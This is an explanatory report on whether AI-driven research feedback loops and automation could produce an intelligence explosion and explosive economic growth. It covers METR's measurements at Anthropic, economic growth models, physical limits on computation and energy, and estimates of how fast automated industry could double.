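| 2.5 times | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3 times | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1. The figures are averages over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. If productivity rose by half over the first 11 points and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last five, each of those five added more than 20%, enough to pass the threshold.

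Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback loop is getting stronger. In one comparison, a Claude model from April 2026 made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But neither figure measures how much one more index point adds to research effort, which we would need to know to run the test.

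Faster progress in AI research also need not spread to everything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI research can accelerate even if only the narrow abilities feed back into it. AI could therefore become much better at programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, while improving slowly at less orderly work.

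Even the narrow loop could speed up briefly and then stall. If two parts of training each use half of the computing power and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that part eventually needs no computing power at all.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about research itself. In an argument that Noahpinion quotes, he compares it to mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving a Millennium Prize problem within a few years. He argues that AI research also has answers a machine can check, so practice should bring similar progress. The comparison works best for tasks such as making existing code run faster. Testing a new design for a large model can require an expensive training run, whereas checking a proof takes little computing.

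### Naam's estimate and the work AI does now

The futurist Ramez Naam gives a lower estimate than Cunningham and colleagues. In his model, which includes diminishing returns at each step, the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with their estimate of a little under 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a second method, which can give a result as low as Naam's. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the share spent on running AI researchers shows how much its research effort grows when it adds more of them. Older studies of the trade-off between training and running models imply that one index point is worth 15 to 30% more AI researchers. If AI researchers took a tenth of the budget, one point would add only 1.5 to 3% to research effort, and the loop strength would be 0.1 to 0.2. The loop would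 reach the threshold only if they took at least half of the budget. But companies don't publish this share, and the trade-off estimates date from 2023.

Naam also points to how little research AI completes alone. Over the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models, working without human help, completed 80% of internal research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. On METR's coding benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview has the same success rate on tasks that would take a person three hours. Real research therefore seems much harder than the benchmark, although the tasks and models differ.

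AI's role appears larger in Anthropic's figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and people still supervised what Claude led. Naam notes that the same graph shows AI leading or collaborating on more than 90% of tasks and completing none of them autonomously.

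The 26% is the share of the work that Claude directs, not a measure of how much faster research goes. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since the work Claude directs still takes time.

Direct measurements of the speed-up vary widely. METR (2026) reports that in a controlled trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In a later trial, some of the same programmers took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both later results include no effect. Both results may also understate the speed-up, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI tended to drop out of the trial.

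Companies' internal measures give much higher numbers. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In informal Slack polls, staff using its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. If research effort really had doubled between two models less than about 4.5 index points apart, the loop would have passed the threshold. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, since people answered them with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had earlier criticised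 a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

Another test for a feedback loop is whether AI models are improving faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past scores and checked which best predicted scores left out of the fit. By April 2026, three of the four measures it examined showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new training method can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research, so this finding is weak evidence of a feedback loop.

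A more direct study followed in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and about fifteen interviews with staff. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

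That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. One explanation METR offers for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. METR also warns, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could exaggerate the speed-up.

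The acceleration is also hard to see from public models alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that they could be read as showing a single jump followed by the old pace. Including newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that progress on a broader measure would triple in pace by 2029.

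METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If that is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it says the evidence behind the 80% estimate has several plausible interpretations.

Outsiders can't check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that disclosing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show other companies how to go faster. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) describes objections from researchers at OpenAI and Google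 DeepMind, who said that the redactions left the published study without enough rigour, or that Anthropic's progress seemed to come from spending on computing power, which was growing even faster. METR's finding about training compute answers only part of the second objection, because experiments also use a great deal of computing power.

Even if METR is right about the doubled pace, the loop may still be too weak to sustain itself. A loop with a strength of 0.5 eventually turns each 1% of improvement from outside inputs into 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2%. METR's result roughly fits Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of a little under 0.6, though the comparison is loose because larger training runs also raise scores. Above a strength of 1, progress would keep accelerating even if Anthropic stopped adding staff and chips. Nobody has observed this, because the company keeps adding both.

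METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion. Its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

Anthropic's safety rules depend on exactly how much AI speeds up its research. In August 2026 the company said that AI was making its research much faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used figures in the private version of Anthropic's risk report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic later told investors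 that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

### What companies would have to publish

The evidence is weakest on how much research effort each additional point of AI capability adds. A company could measure this by randomly assigning teams a newer or older model and comparing how much useful research each group completes. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest publishing the share of technical advances that AI produces. This share would be more informative than lines of code, provided someone outside the company could check what counts as an advance.

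To estimate r, outsiders need to know how fast algorithms are improving and how fast research inputs are growing. Companies would have to publish the computing power used to train each model since 2024 to show the improvement in algorithms, preferably with results at several model sizes, which would also show how much progress depends on scale. To show the growth in inputs, they would have to publish their yearly research spending, broken down into staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

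A survey could give a first indication of whether labour can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice of both. If doubling either one alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, the shortage of chips will hold back even a very large AI workforce. Randomly assigning extra researchers and chips to different teams would give stronger evidence but cost much more, though using AI researchers instead of people would reduce the cost.

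## Economic objections and the tasks that do not speed up

Even if AI research sped up without limit, the whole economy might not. People want food, housing and nursing as well as software, and better algorithms may do little to speed up some of the work of providing them. Just as a shortage of chips can hold back AI research, any work that people still have to do themselves could hold back the wider economy. Economists disagree about how much this work would limit growth and how long any of it would remain.

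### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy. Industries that improve slowly still have to raise wages, or their workers would leave for other jobs. Their prices therefore rise relative to everything else, an effect economists call the cost disease, and they take up a growing share of spending.

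Suppose 100 workers can each produce one unit of goods or one unit of care a day, and people want equal amounts of both. Fifty workers make goods and fifty provide care. If factory workers become ten times as productive, about nine workers can make all the goods people want, and the other 91 can provide care. Output of each rises from 50 units to about 91, a gain of 82%. A second tenfold improvement leaves about one worker in the factories and raises output by only another 9%.

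Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for this effect in 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose share, but this slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. The effect could be larger if AI widened the gap between fast and slow industries. Rapid improvement in one input can also do little for overall growth by itself. The cost of computing fell by about 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, yet American productivity growth peaked in the 1950s.

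### Tasks as weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply Baumol's idea to automation. In their model, output Y comes from many tasks, and either people or machines do each one:

Y = (average of Xᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Xᵢ is the amount of task i done, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, now between tasks. They assume σ is below 1. Every task is then a weak link, because no amount of the other tasks can fully make up for a lack of it.

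At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. If 90% of tasks get done in amount a and the other 10% in amount b, the formula becomes

1/Y = 0.9/a + 0.1/b

Both amounts start at 1, so Y is also 1. The table shows what happens when a rises and b stays the same.

| Productivity in 90% of tasks | Total output |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times |
| infinite | 10 times |

Output can therefore rise at most tenfold. That is still a large increase, which would take 116 years at 2% annual growth. Coey (2025) similarly argues that the cost disease can slow total growth even while AI transforms large parts of the economy and living standards rise a lot.

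The limit also assumes that nobody changes jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, let workers and equipment move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. Each remaining task then gets ten times the input, b rises to 10, and output rises a hundredfold. Retraining programmers as nurses takes time, so the gain would probably be between the two figures, at least at first.

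If f is the share of tasks that machines have not taken over, output is 1/f when the remaining tasks stay as they are, and 1/f² when the freed inputs move to them. With 1% left, output would be 100 or 10,000 times its starting level. Growth depends on how f shrinks:

- If f falls by 1% of its current value each year, output grows by about 1% or 2% a year, for ever. Automation never stops, but growth is only exponential.
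- If f starts at 10% and falls by one percentage point a year, output without any movement of inputs is 100/(10 − t), a hyperbola that reaches infinity in year ten.

To keep growth above 30% a year, machines would have to take over about 23% of the remaining tasks every year, or 12% if the inputs freed by automation move to other tasks.

The infinity in year ten comes from assuming that machines are infinitely productive. If they were 1,000 times as productive as people, automating the last tasks would cause a burst of growth that raised output to 1,000 times its original level. Growth after that would depend on how fast machines could multiply and improve.

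Steady automation explains how machines could have taken over work for two centuries without causing explosive growth. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines end up doing nearly every task but earn only about a third of all income, because what they produce has become so cheap. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that people did 67% of the tasks in American business in 1950, 45% in 1975, 28% in 2000 and 19% in 2023. The share fell by 1.6% to 1.9% a year in each period, so the pace of automation was close to steady.

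### When the model yields a singularity

Once machines do every task in production, output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is their productivity. If people invest a constant share s of output, the stock grows at the rate sA, minus wear and tear. Research that keeps raising A therefore keeps raising the growth rate. If A grows exponentially, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is still finite on every date.

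A finite-time singularity can come from automating research instead. Suppose people still make all the goods, but machines do all the research:

dA/dt = KA^φ

dK/dt = sAL

L is the number of workers, and φ measures how much existing technology helps research, as in Kremer's model. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which do more research. Aghion and colleagues show that the level of technology, A, becomes infinite at a finite date if φ is above 0.

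This condition looks hard to meet. Jones and Tonetti use a φ of −2 for the whole economy, based on earlier estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find. With that value and no wear and tear, technology in the two equations grows only linearly in the long run. Equivalently, the returns to research, r, are only about 0.3 for the whole economy, far below the estimates for AI software.

Automating both production and research makes a singularity much easier to reach, because machines then also produce more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would be hyperbolic if doubling all physical inputs raised output by more than about 60%. Economists usually expect output to double, since a second identical factory should produce as much as the first. The calculation assumes that people can double every input that matters, including land and energy.

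Whether an explosion can occur also depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires that people no longer be essential to any task in the automated process. If σ is exactly 1, automating half the tasks in both production and research can be enough, provided φ is as high as 0.5. If σ is above 1, machines can make up for any shortage of people, so accumulating machines can be enough to cause an explosion.

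An intelligence explosion would not be enough by itself to produce a singularity in output, because physical work would still limit output even if thinking became infinitely productive. A superintelligence would also have to keep finding ways to do physical work better. If physical productivity had a ceiling, robots could still build more robots at a steady percentage rate, but output would not reach a singularity.

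### Two readings of the same bottleneck

Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive if world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30% in a year. They give three arguments for expecting this from AI that can do most or all human work. One is the feedback loop between output, machines and research. Another is that companies could build more AI workers, which requires no new ideas. They estimate that hardware to match one brain would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, and that an economy investing 20% of its output could then grow by 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assume, the economy would have to invest all its output to grow that fast.

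Their third argument concerns the hundredfold jump from automating 90% of tasks. Average growth would exceed 30% a year only if that jump took less than about 17.5 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu then review nine objections. They think it unlikely that regulation, shortages of inputs such as land, slow automation, the difficulty of getting AI to reliably do what people want, or flaws in the statistics would prevent explosive growth. They consider four others very unlikely to do so: research that proves harder than expected, a preference for human work, the modest effect of earlier technologies, and physical limits. Even so, if such AI arrives, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about 50%. Weak objections can add up, since five independent obstacles that each had a 15% chance of preventing explosive growth would together have a 56% chance of preventing it. Erdil and Besiroglu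 point out that the obstacles are probably not independent, which lowers the combined chance.

Their confidence depends heavily on σ. They use about 0.7 to estimate how much a preference for human work would limit growth, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for tasks in production. The table shows how much output would rise if 90% of tasks became infinitely productive.

| σ | Remaining tasks unchanged | Freed inputs move to them |
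|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 215 times | 2,150 times |

For production, Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour that range from 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti explain that this differs from the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also switch a task from workers to machines. This switching makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks are, so the range is probably too high for this formula.

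Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. With their lower value, Jones and Tonetti find that making software infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1%. If AI became infinitely productive at all the thinking work that people do, about a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. These figures assume nobody changes jobs. If the freed workers could do the remaining work equally well, automating all thinking work would raise output by about 78%.

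Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth when automation produces ideas and ideas speed up automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. A simple hyperbola with the same feedback and starting growth would become infinite in about 22 years, but this faster simulation takes almost 40. It also starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the usual rate, so it was ahead of the real economy from the beginning.

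The slow version is sensitive to a small change in one assumption. Growth explodes if Φ, a measure of feedback, passes 1. Φ is 0.95 in the slow version, and it would pass 1 if machines' share of income settled at 38% instead of 36%. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share was already 42% in 2023. The history behind both simulations is also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum rate at which machines have been gaining on people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

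Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, partly because it forecasts earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti do. That prediction is compatible with their equations, since their model would give an explosion in the 2030s if machines took over the last tasks then.

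### Nordhaus's tests and where they stand now

In Nordhaus's model, a singularity arises because machines easily replace labour (elasticity of substitution σ = 1.25) and improve by 10% a year. Growth looks ordinary for decades but becomes extreme after about 70 years. He checked American data for six signs that should appear before such a singularity. Two were weakly positive, and the other four were negative or ambiguous.

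Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of the six every month, and the table shows its July ratings.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, data to about 2015 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | ambiguous | not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | no | neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | yes, weakly | strong |
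| Capital is growing faster than output | no | not tracked |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | yes, weakly | mild to strong |
| Poor measurement hides fast productivity growth | no | not tracked |

The lab dropped two signs because they are hard to measure regularly. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move either way, since better machines produce more per unit of capital. It added series such as interest rates and electricity generation. Of its 12 indicators, two gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral.

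The lab rates each indicator by simulating how it might have moved after 2019 if it had only fluctuated around its 2010 level. A value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% as strong evidence. Two or three of the 12 indicators would be expected to reach at least the mild level by chance, and six actually did. But an upward trend that began before 2019 also counts as evidence under this method. The two indicators rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of capital made up of software and research, both continue such trends. Nordhaus had already found similar trends, so the overall picture has changed little.

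His dates deserve less weight than his tests. He defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year, which in his model happens when capital receives about 80% of income. He put that around 2100 by extending the recent trend in a straight line, which is a poor way to forecast a process that should accelerate. An economy could also fail some of the tests and still be heading for a singularity. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, for example, tasks always remain hard to substitute for one another, and capital's share can stay constant while machines take over almost all of them.

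### The American economy in 2026

Axios (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported the government's revised estimate of annualised growth for July to September. At that rate, output rises by about 1.1% in three months, whereas growth of 30% a year would require 6.8%. The government raised its estimate partly because of business investment driven by AI. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not the centre later makes anyone more productive.

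Productivity is a better guide to what AI already contributes. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That rise was at the low end of the range over the past two years. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson had estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). He thought the benefits of earlier investment in AI were starting to appear, but wanted several more periods of strong growth before calling it a trend. Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no break in productivity growth by July, and the third-quarter figure is below Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025.

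Limited use is one likely reason generative AI has not raised productivity more. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate that generative AI was used in only 5.7% of American working hours in mid-2025. Even if it had doubled output in those hours, the gain would have been a one-time 5.7% rise in total output.

*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) puts employees' pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, with 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share is higher in measures that count the self-employed or leave out depreciation. Automation would reduce labour's share, but so would a rise in profits from other causes, and Nordhaus found that capital's share was rising long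 before today's AI. A falling share also need not mean falling wages. In Nordhaus's simulation, workers' share of output becomes tiny, but output grows so much that their wages soar.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's thinking work by 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year, and labour's share falls from 60% to 45% on the paper's broader measure. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The 2026 figures look much more like the modest scenario, but there are still four years for the extreme one to develop.

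Steady growth and an approaching explosion can look almost identical at first. Suppose people still do 19% of tasks, machines take over 0.4 percentage points of that this year, and output is 1/f as before. Output then grows by about 2.1%. Growth stays at that rate forever if machines keep taking over the same percentage of the remaining tasks. If they instead take over 0.4 points every year, they reach the last task after 47.5 years and growth explodes. Five years into this second case, however, growth would still be only about 2.4%, and an ordinary recession or boom would hide the difference. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, futures with and without an eventual explosion are indistinguishable for 75 years.

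Many economists take seriously the possibility that AI will transform the economy, without waiting for data to confirm it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement, signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Daron Acemoglu joined them, though in 2024 he had suggested that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade.

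### What measured output misses

In *Now you see it, now you don't*, Khanna (2026) reports the economist Michael Spence's view that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. The statistics do miss some benefits, because people pay nothing for services such as online search. But Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free content would have raised American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. Free services would have to become far more valuable for the statistics to miss explosive growth.

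When an enormous improvement adds little to measured output, the measurement may be correct. If people value different goods according to the weak-link formula, output rises exactly in step with their satisfaction. Unlimited software would then add little to output because it would be worth little to people who still lacked housing or care.

Economic output can understate how powerful or dangerous AI has become. Erdil and Besiroglu note that chip production, energy use or military strength could grow explosively even if people's preference for human work held total output back. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links could delay the benefits of AI while bringing its risks forward. Large gains require machines that can do the vast majority of essential tasks, but an attacker needs to disrupt only one. An AI that was superhuman only at writing software could help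 someone hack the financial system, even if it had barely raised output.

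## Physical limits on growth, computation and signalling

Better machines could eventually do almost any task that now limits economic growth, but they cannot send signals faster than light, and nearly all the energy they use turns into heat. Physical limits like these rule out infinite growth in anything that needs matter, energy or space. The possible growth before reaching these limits ranges from about 500-fold for energy use on Earth to about 10³⁵-fold for the speed of a computer.

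### The speed of light

If a civilization expanded in every direction at the speed of light, c, then after a time t it would have reached a volume of

V = 4πc³t³/3

This volume grows at a rate of 3/t, which is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. As Sandberg notes, exponential growth in resources must therefore end even if people settle space.

Exponential growth in energy use would end fairly soon by astronomical standards. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts and the Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶, so growth of 2% a year would require the Sun's whole output in about 1,500 years. Our neighbourhood has roughly one star per 250 cubic light-years. Even if stars were that common everywhere and all as bright as the Sun, after about 2,500 years the same growth would require the output of every star reachable at light speed by then. Most stars are dimmer, so the real limit would come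 earlier.

Spacecraft still travel far below this limit. Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres a second, less than a 17,000th of the speed of light. At that speed, the reachable volume is about five trillion times smaller. Signals, however, can hardly get any faster. In his 2018 article, Sandberg notes that radio waves already travel at nearly the speed of light and signals in optical fibre at about 70% of it. Bandwidth can still increase, but if it keeps growing by 50% a year, it will reach physical limits before 2100.

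The limit on reachable volume mainly affects the model based on population and output, because both need space and materials. The limit on signal speed matters most for compression, because the faster a mind thinks, the longer it seems to wait for a signal to cross a given distance.

### Energy, memory and speed in a computer

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat a computer must give off when it erases one bit:

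E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second on 700 watts, so each calculation uses enough energy to erase about 250 million bits. If a calculation needs to erase only a few hundred bits, the chip is about a million times less efficient than it could be. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could improve by about the same factor, but only about a hundredfold with the current type of technology.

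This limit affects the intelligence explosion, because AI that designs better chips will eventually reach it. But it applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy.

Memory has a limit too. Jacob Bekenstein found that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

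bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. By Einstein's E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so within a radius of one metre it can hold about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits. A 30-terabyte hard disk, which weighs less than a kilogram, holds 2.4 × 10¹⁴, about 10²⁹ times less. Ordinary matter probably can't get close to the bound. At one bit per atom, which Sandberg considers a likely limit for molecular memory, a kilogram of carbon would hold 5 × 10²⁵ bits.

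In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could run. Quantum mechanics requires a system with average energy E to take at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state. It can therefore take at most 2E/πħ steps a second, which for a kilogram of matter is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰. Lloyd's computer would hold about 10³¹ bits and run roughly 10³⁵ times as fast as an H100 GPU. To reach that speed it would have to use all its mass as energy, and Sandberg compares its matter to a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang.

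Chemical bonds set a much lower limit. Above about 10¹⁵ changes of state per second, each change takes more energy than the bonds can withstand, and the machine breaks up. Current computers run about 100,000 times slower than that.

Bekenstein's and Lloyd's limits are the most relevant to the compression account because both limit what a small object can do. They allow far more than any known material can achieve, but a civilization at the density of a black hole would need nearly all of what they allow. A computer that took one step every femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) would have to be tiny, because a signal can travel only 300 nanometres per step. A diamond sphere of that radius contains about 20 billion atoms.

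### How long energy use can grow before waste heat matters

Growth on Earth will meet a limit long before any of these. Spread over the Earth's surface, the heat from human energy use comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the extra greenhouse effect people have caused. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much the planet would warm if this heat kept growing. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, until it loses as much heat as it gains. The resulting rise in temperature is

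ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q/(S(1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1]

T₀ is the average surface temperature without waste heat (288 kelvin, or 15°C), and Q is the waste heat per square metre. S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the share of that sunlight the Earth reflects (0.3).

Balbi and Lingam use two danger levels: a rapid temperature rise of about 6°C, which might make ecosystems collapse worldwide, and a rise of about 42°C, which could cause the planet to lose its liquid water. According to the formula, these rises require about 20 and 172 watts of waste heat per square metre, respectively. If energy use grows at a yearly rate g, waste heat rises from 0.04 to Q watts per square metre in ln(Q/0.04)/ln(1 + g) years.

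| Growth in energy use | Years to 1°C | Years to 6°C | Years to 42°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 223 | 315 | 423 |
| 3% a year | 150 | 211 | 283 |
| 30% a year | 17 | 24 | 32 |
| Doubling every year | 6 | 9 | 12 |

At 2 to 3% growth a year, waste heat alone would therefore become dangerous in two to three centuries. This warming would add to any from greenhouse gases, and switching entirely to nuclear fusion wouldn't prevent it. The formula is crude and probably underestimates the warming. For 1.2 watts per square metre it gives 0.36°C, while detailed climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. But because growth is exponential, errors of this size make little difference to the dates. Even cutting waste heat to a tenth would delay the danger by only 116 years at 2% growth.

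Solar power warms the Earth less, because most of the sunlight would have warmed it anyway. The added heat comes only from light that the dark panels absorb but the ground would have reflected. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that people could increase energy use a hundredfold by capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts. On Balbi and Lingam's figures, this would warm the Earth by at most about 0.4°C. Covering the whole planet with perfect panels would supply about 8,500 times today's energy use but warm the planet by 27°C.

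Economists object that output can grow without more energy. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) finds that world power use grew by 2.07% a year between 1965 and 2020. Combined growth in population and income per head was about 3.3% a year, while output per unit of power rose by 1.2% a year. If the population stopped growing and the other trends continued, power use would rise by 0.5% a year, and the heat limit would be 1,500 to 2,000 years away. If income growth also slowed to 1.2% a year, power use would not need to rise.

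In the paper's fuller model, the date when the economy reaches the heat limit depends mainly on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The economy reaches the limit in under 200 years if β is 1.1, but never reaches it if β is 0.9. Nobody can measure β precisely enough to choose between these values.

Steady gains in efficiency are hard to sustain over long periods. At 1.2% a year for a thousand years, each unit of energy would have to produce about 150,000 times as much value as it does now. This is conceivable for software or entertainment but not for steel, because making steel from ore already takes only two or three times the theoretical minimum energy. The economy would have to consist almost entirely of things that need very little energy, or move its heavy industry into space, where the heat would not warm the Earth.

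Faster growth would bring the limit much closer. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) estimates that growth would reach its thermodynamic limit in less than 400 years on ordinary trends, but only about 26 years after the invention of an artificial superintelligence. The 26-year figure is close to the table's result for 30% growth.

### How fast factories, power and robots could double

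World power use has doubled about every 34 years since 1965. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Today it makes no sense to build factories much faster than the workforce grows, because there would be nobody to run them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make their own workers, nearly all output could go into building more factories.

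Binder calculates the rate from American government tables for 2017, which record what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment they own, using John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. With robots and chips in place of workers, output doubles in well under two years, even allowing for construction time. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. The only new technology this requires is AI that can do human work. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

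The change would start more slowly, because today's economy makes few robots and too few of the machines needed to build them. In Binder's simulations, total output takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in two more, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect growth to begin before robots are ready, with AI directing human workers. They guess that better-directed workers, better-run firms and office workers moving into manual jobs could raise physical output about tenfold. To estimate how fast growth could be once robots follow, they compare the $2.6 trillion of value that American manufacturing added in 2022 with its $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that ratio, factories could reproduce themselves in about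 two years. They shorten this to around one year because automated factories could run day and night under better management, though elsewhere they allow "a few years".

They also expect the process to accelerate. In other industries, costs have usually halved after one to five doublings of production, and cheaper robots can multiply faster. They use animals as a guide to the maximum speed, since rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Their extrapolation gives final doubling times of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on how fast costs fall. No factory could copy itself in less than a second, so these cost trends cannot continue all the way to the limit.

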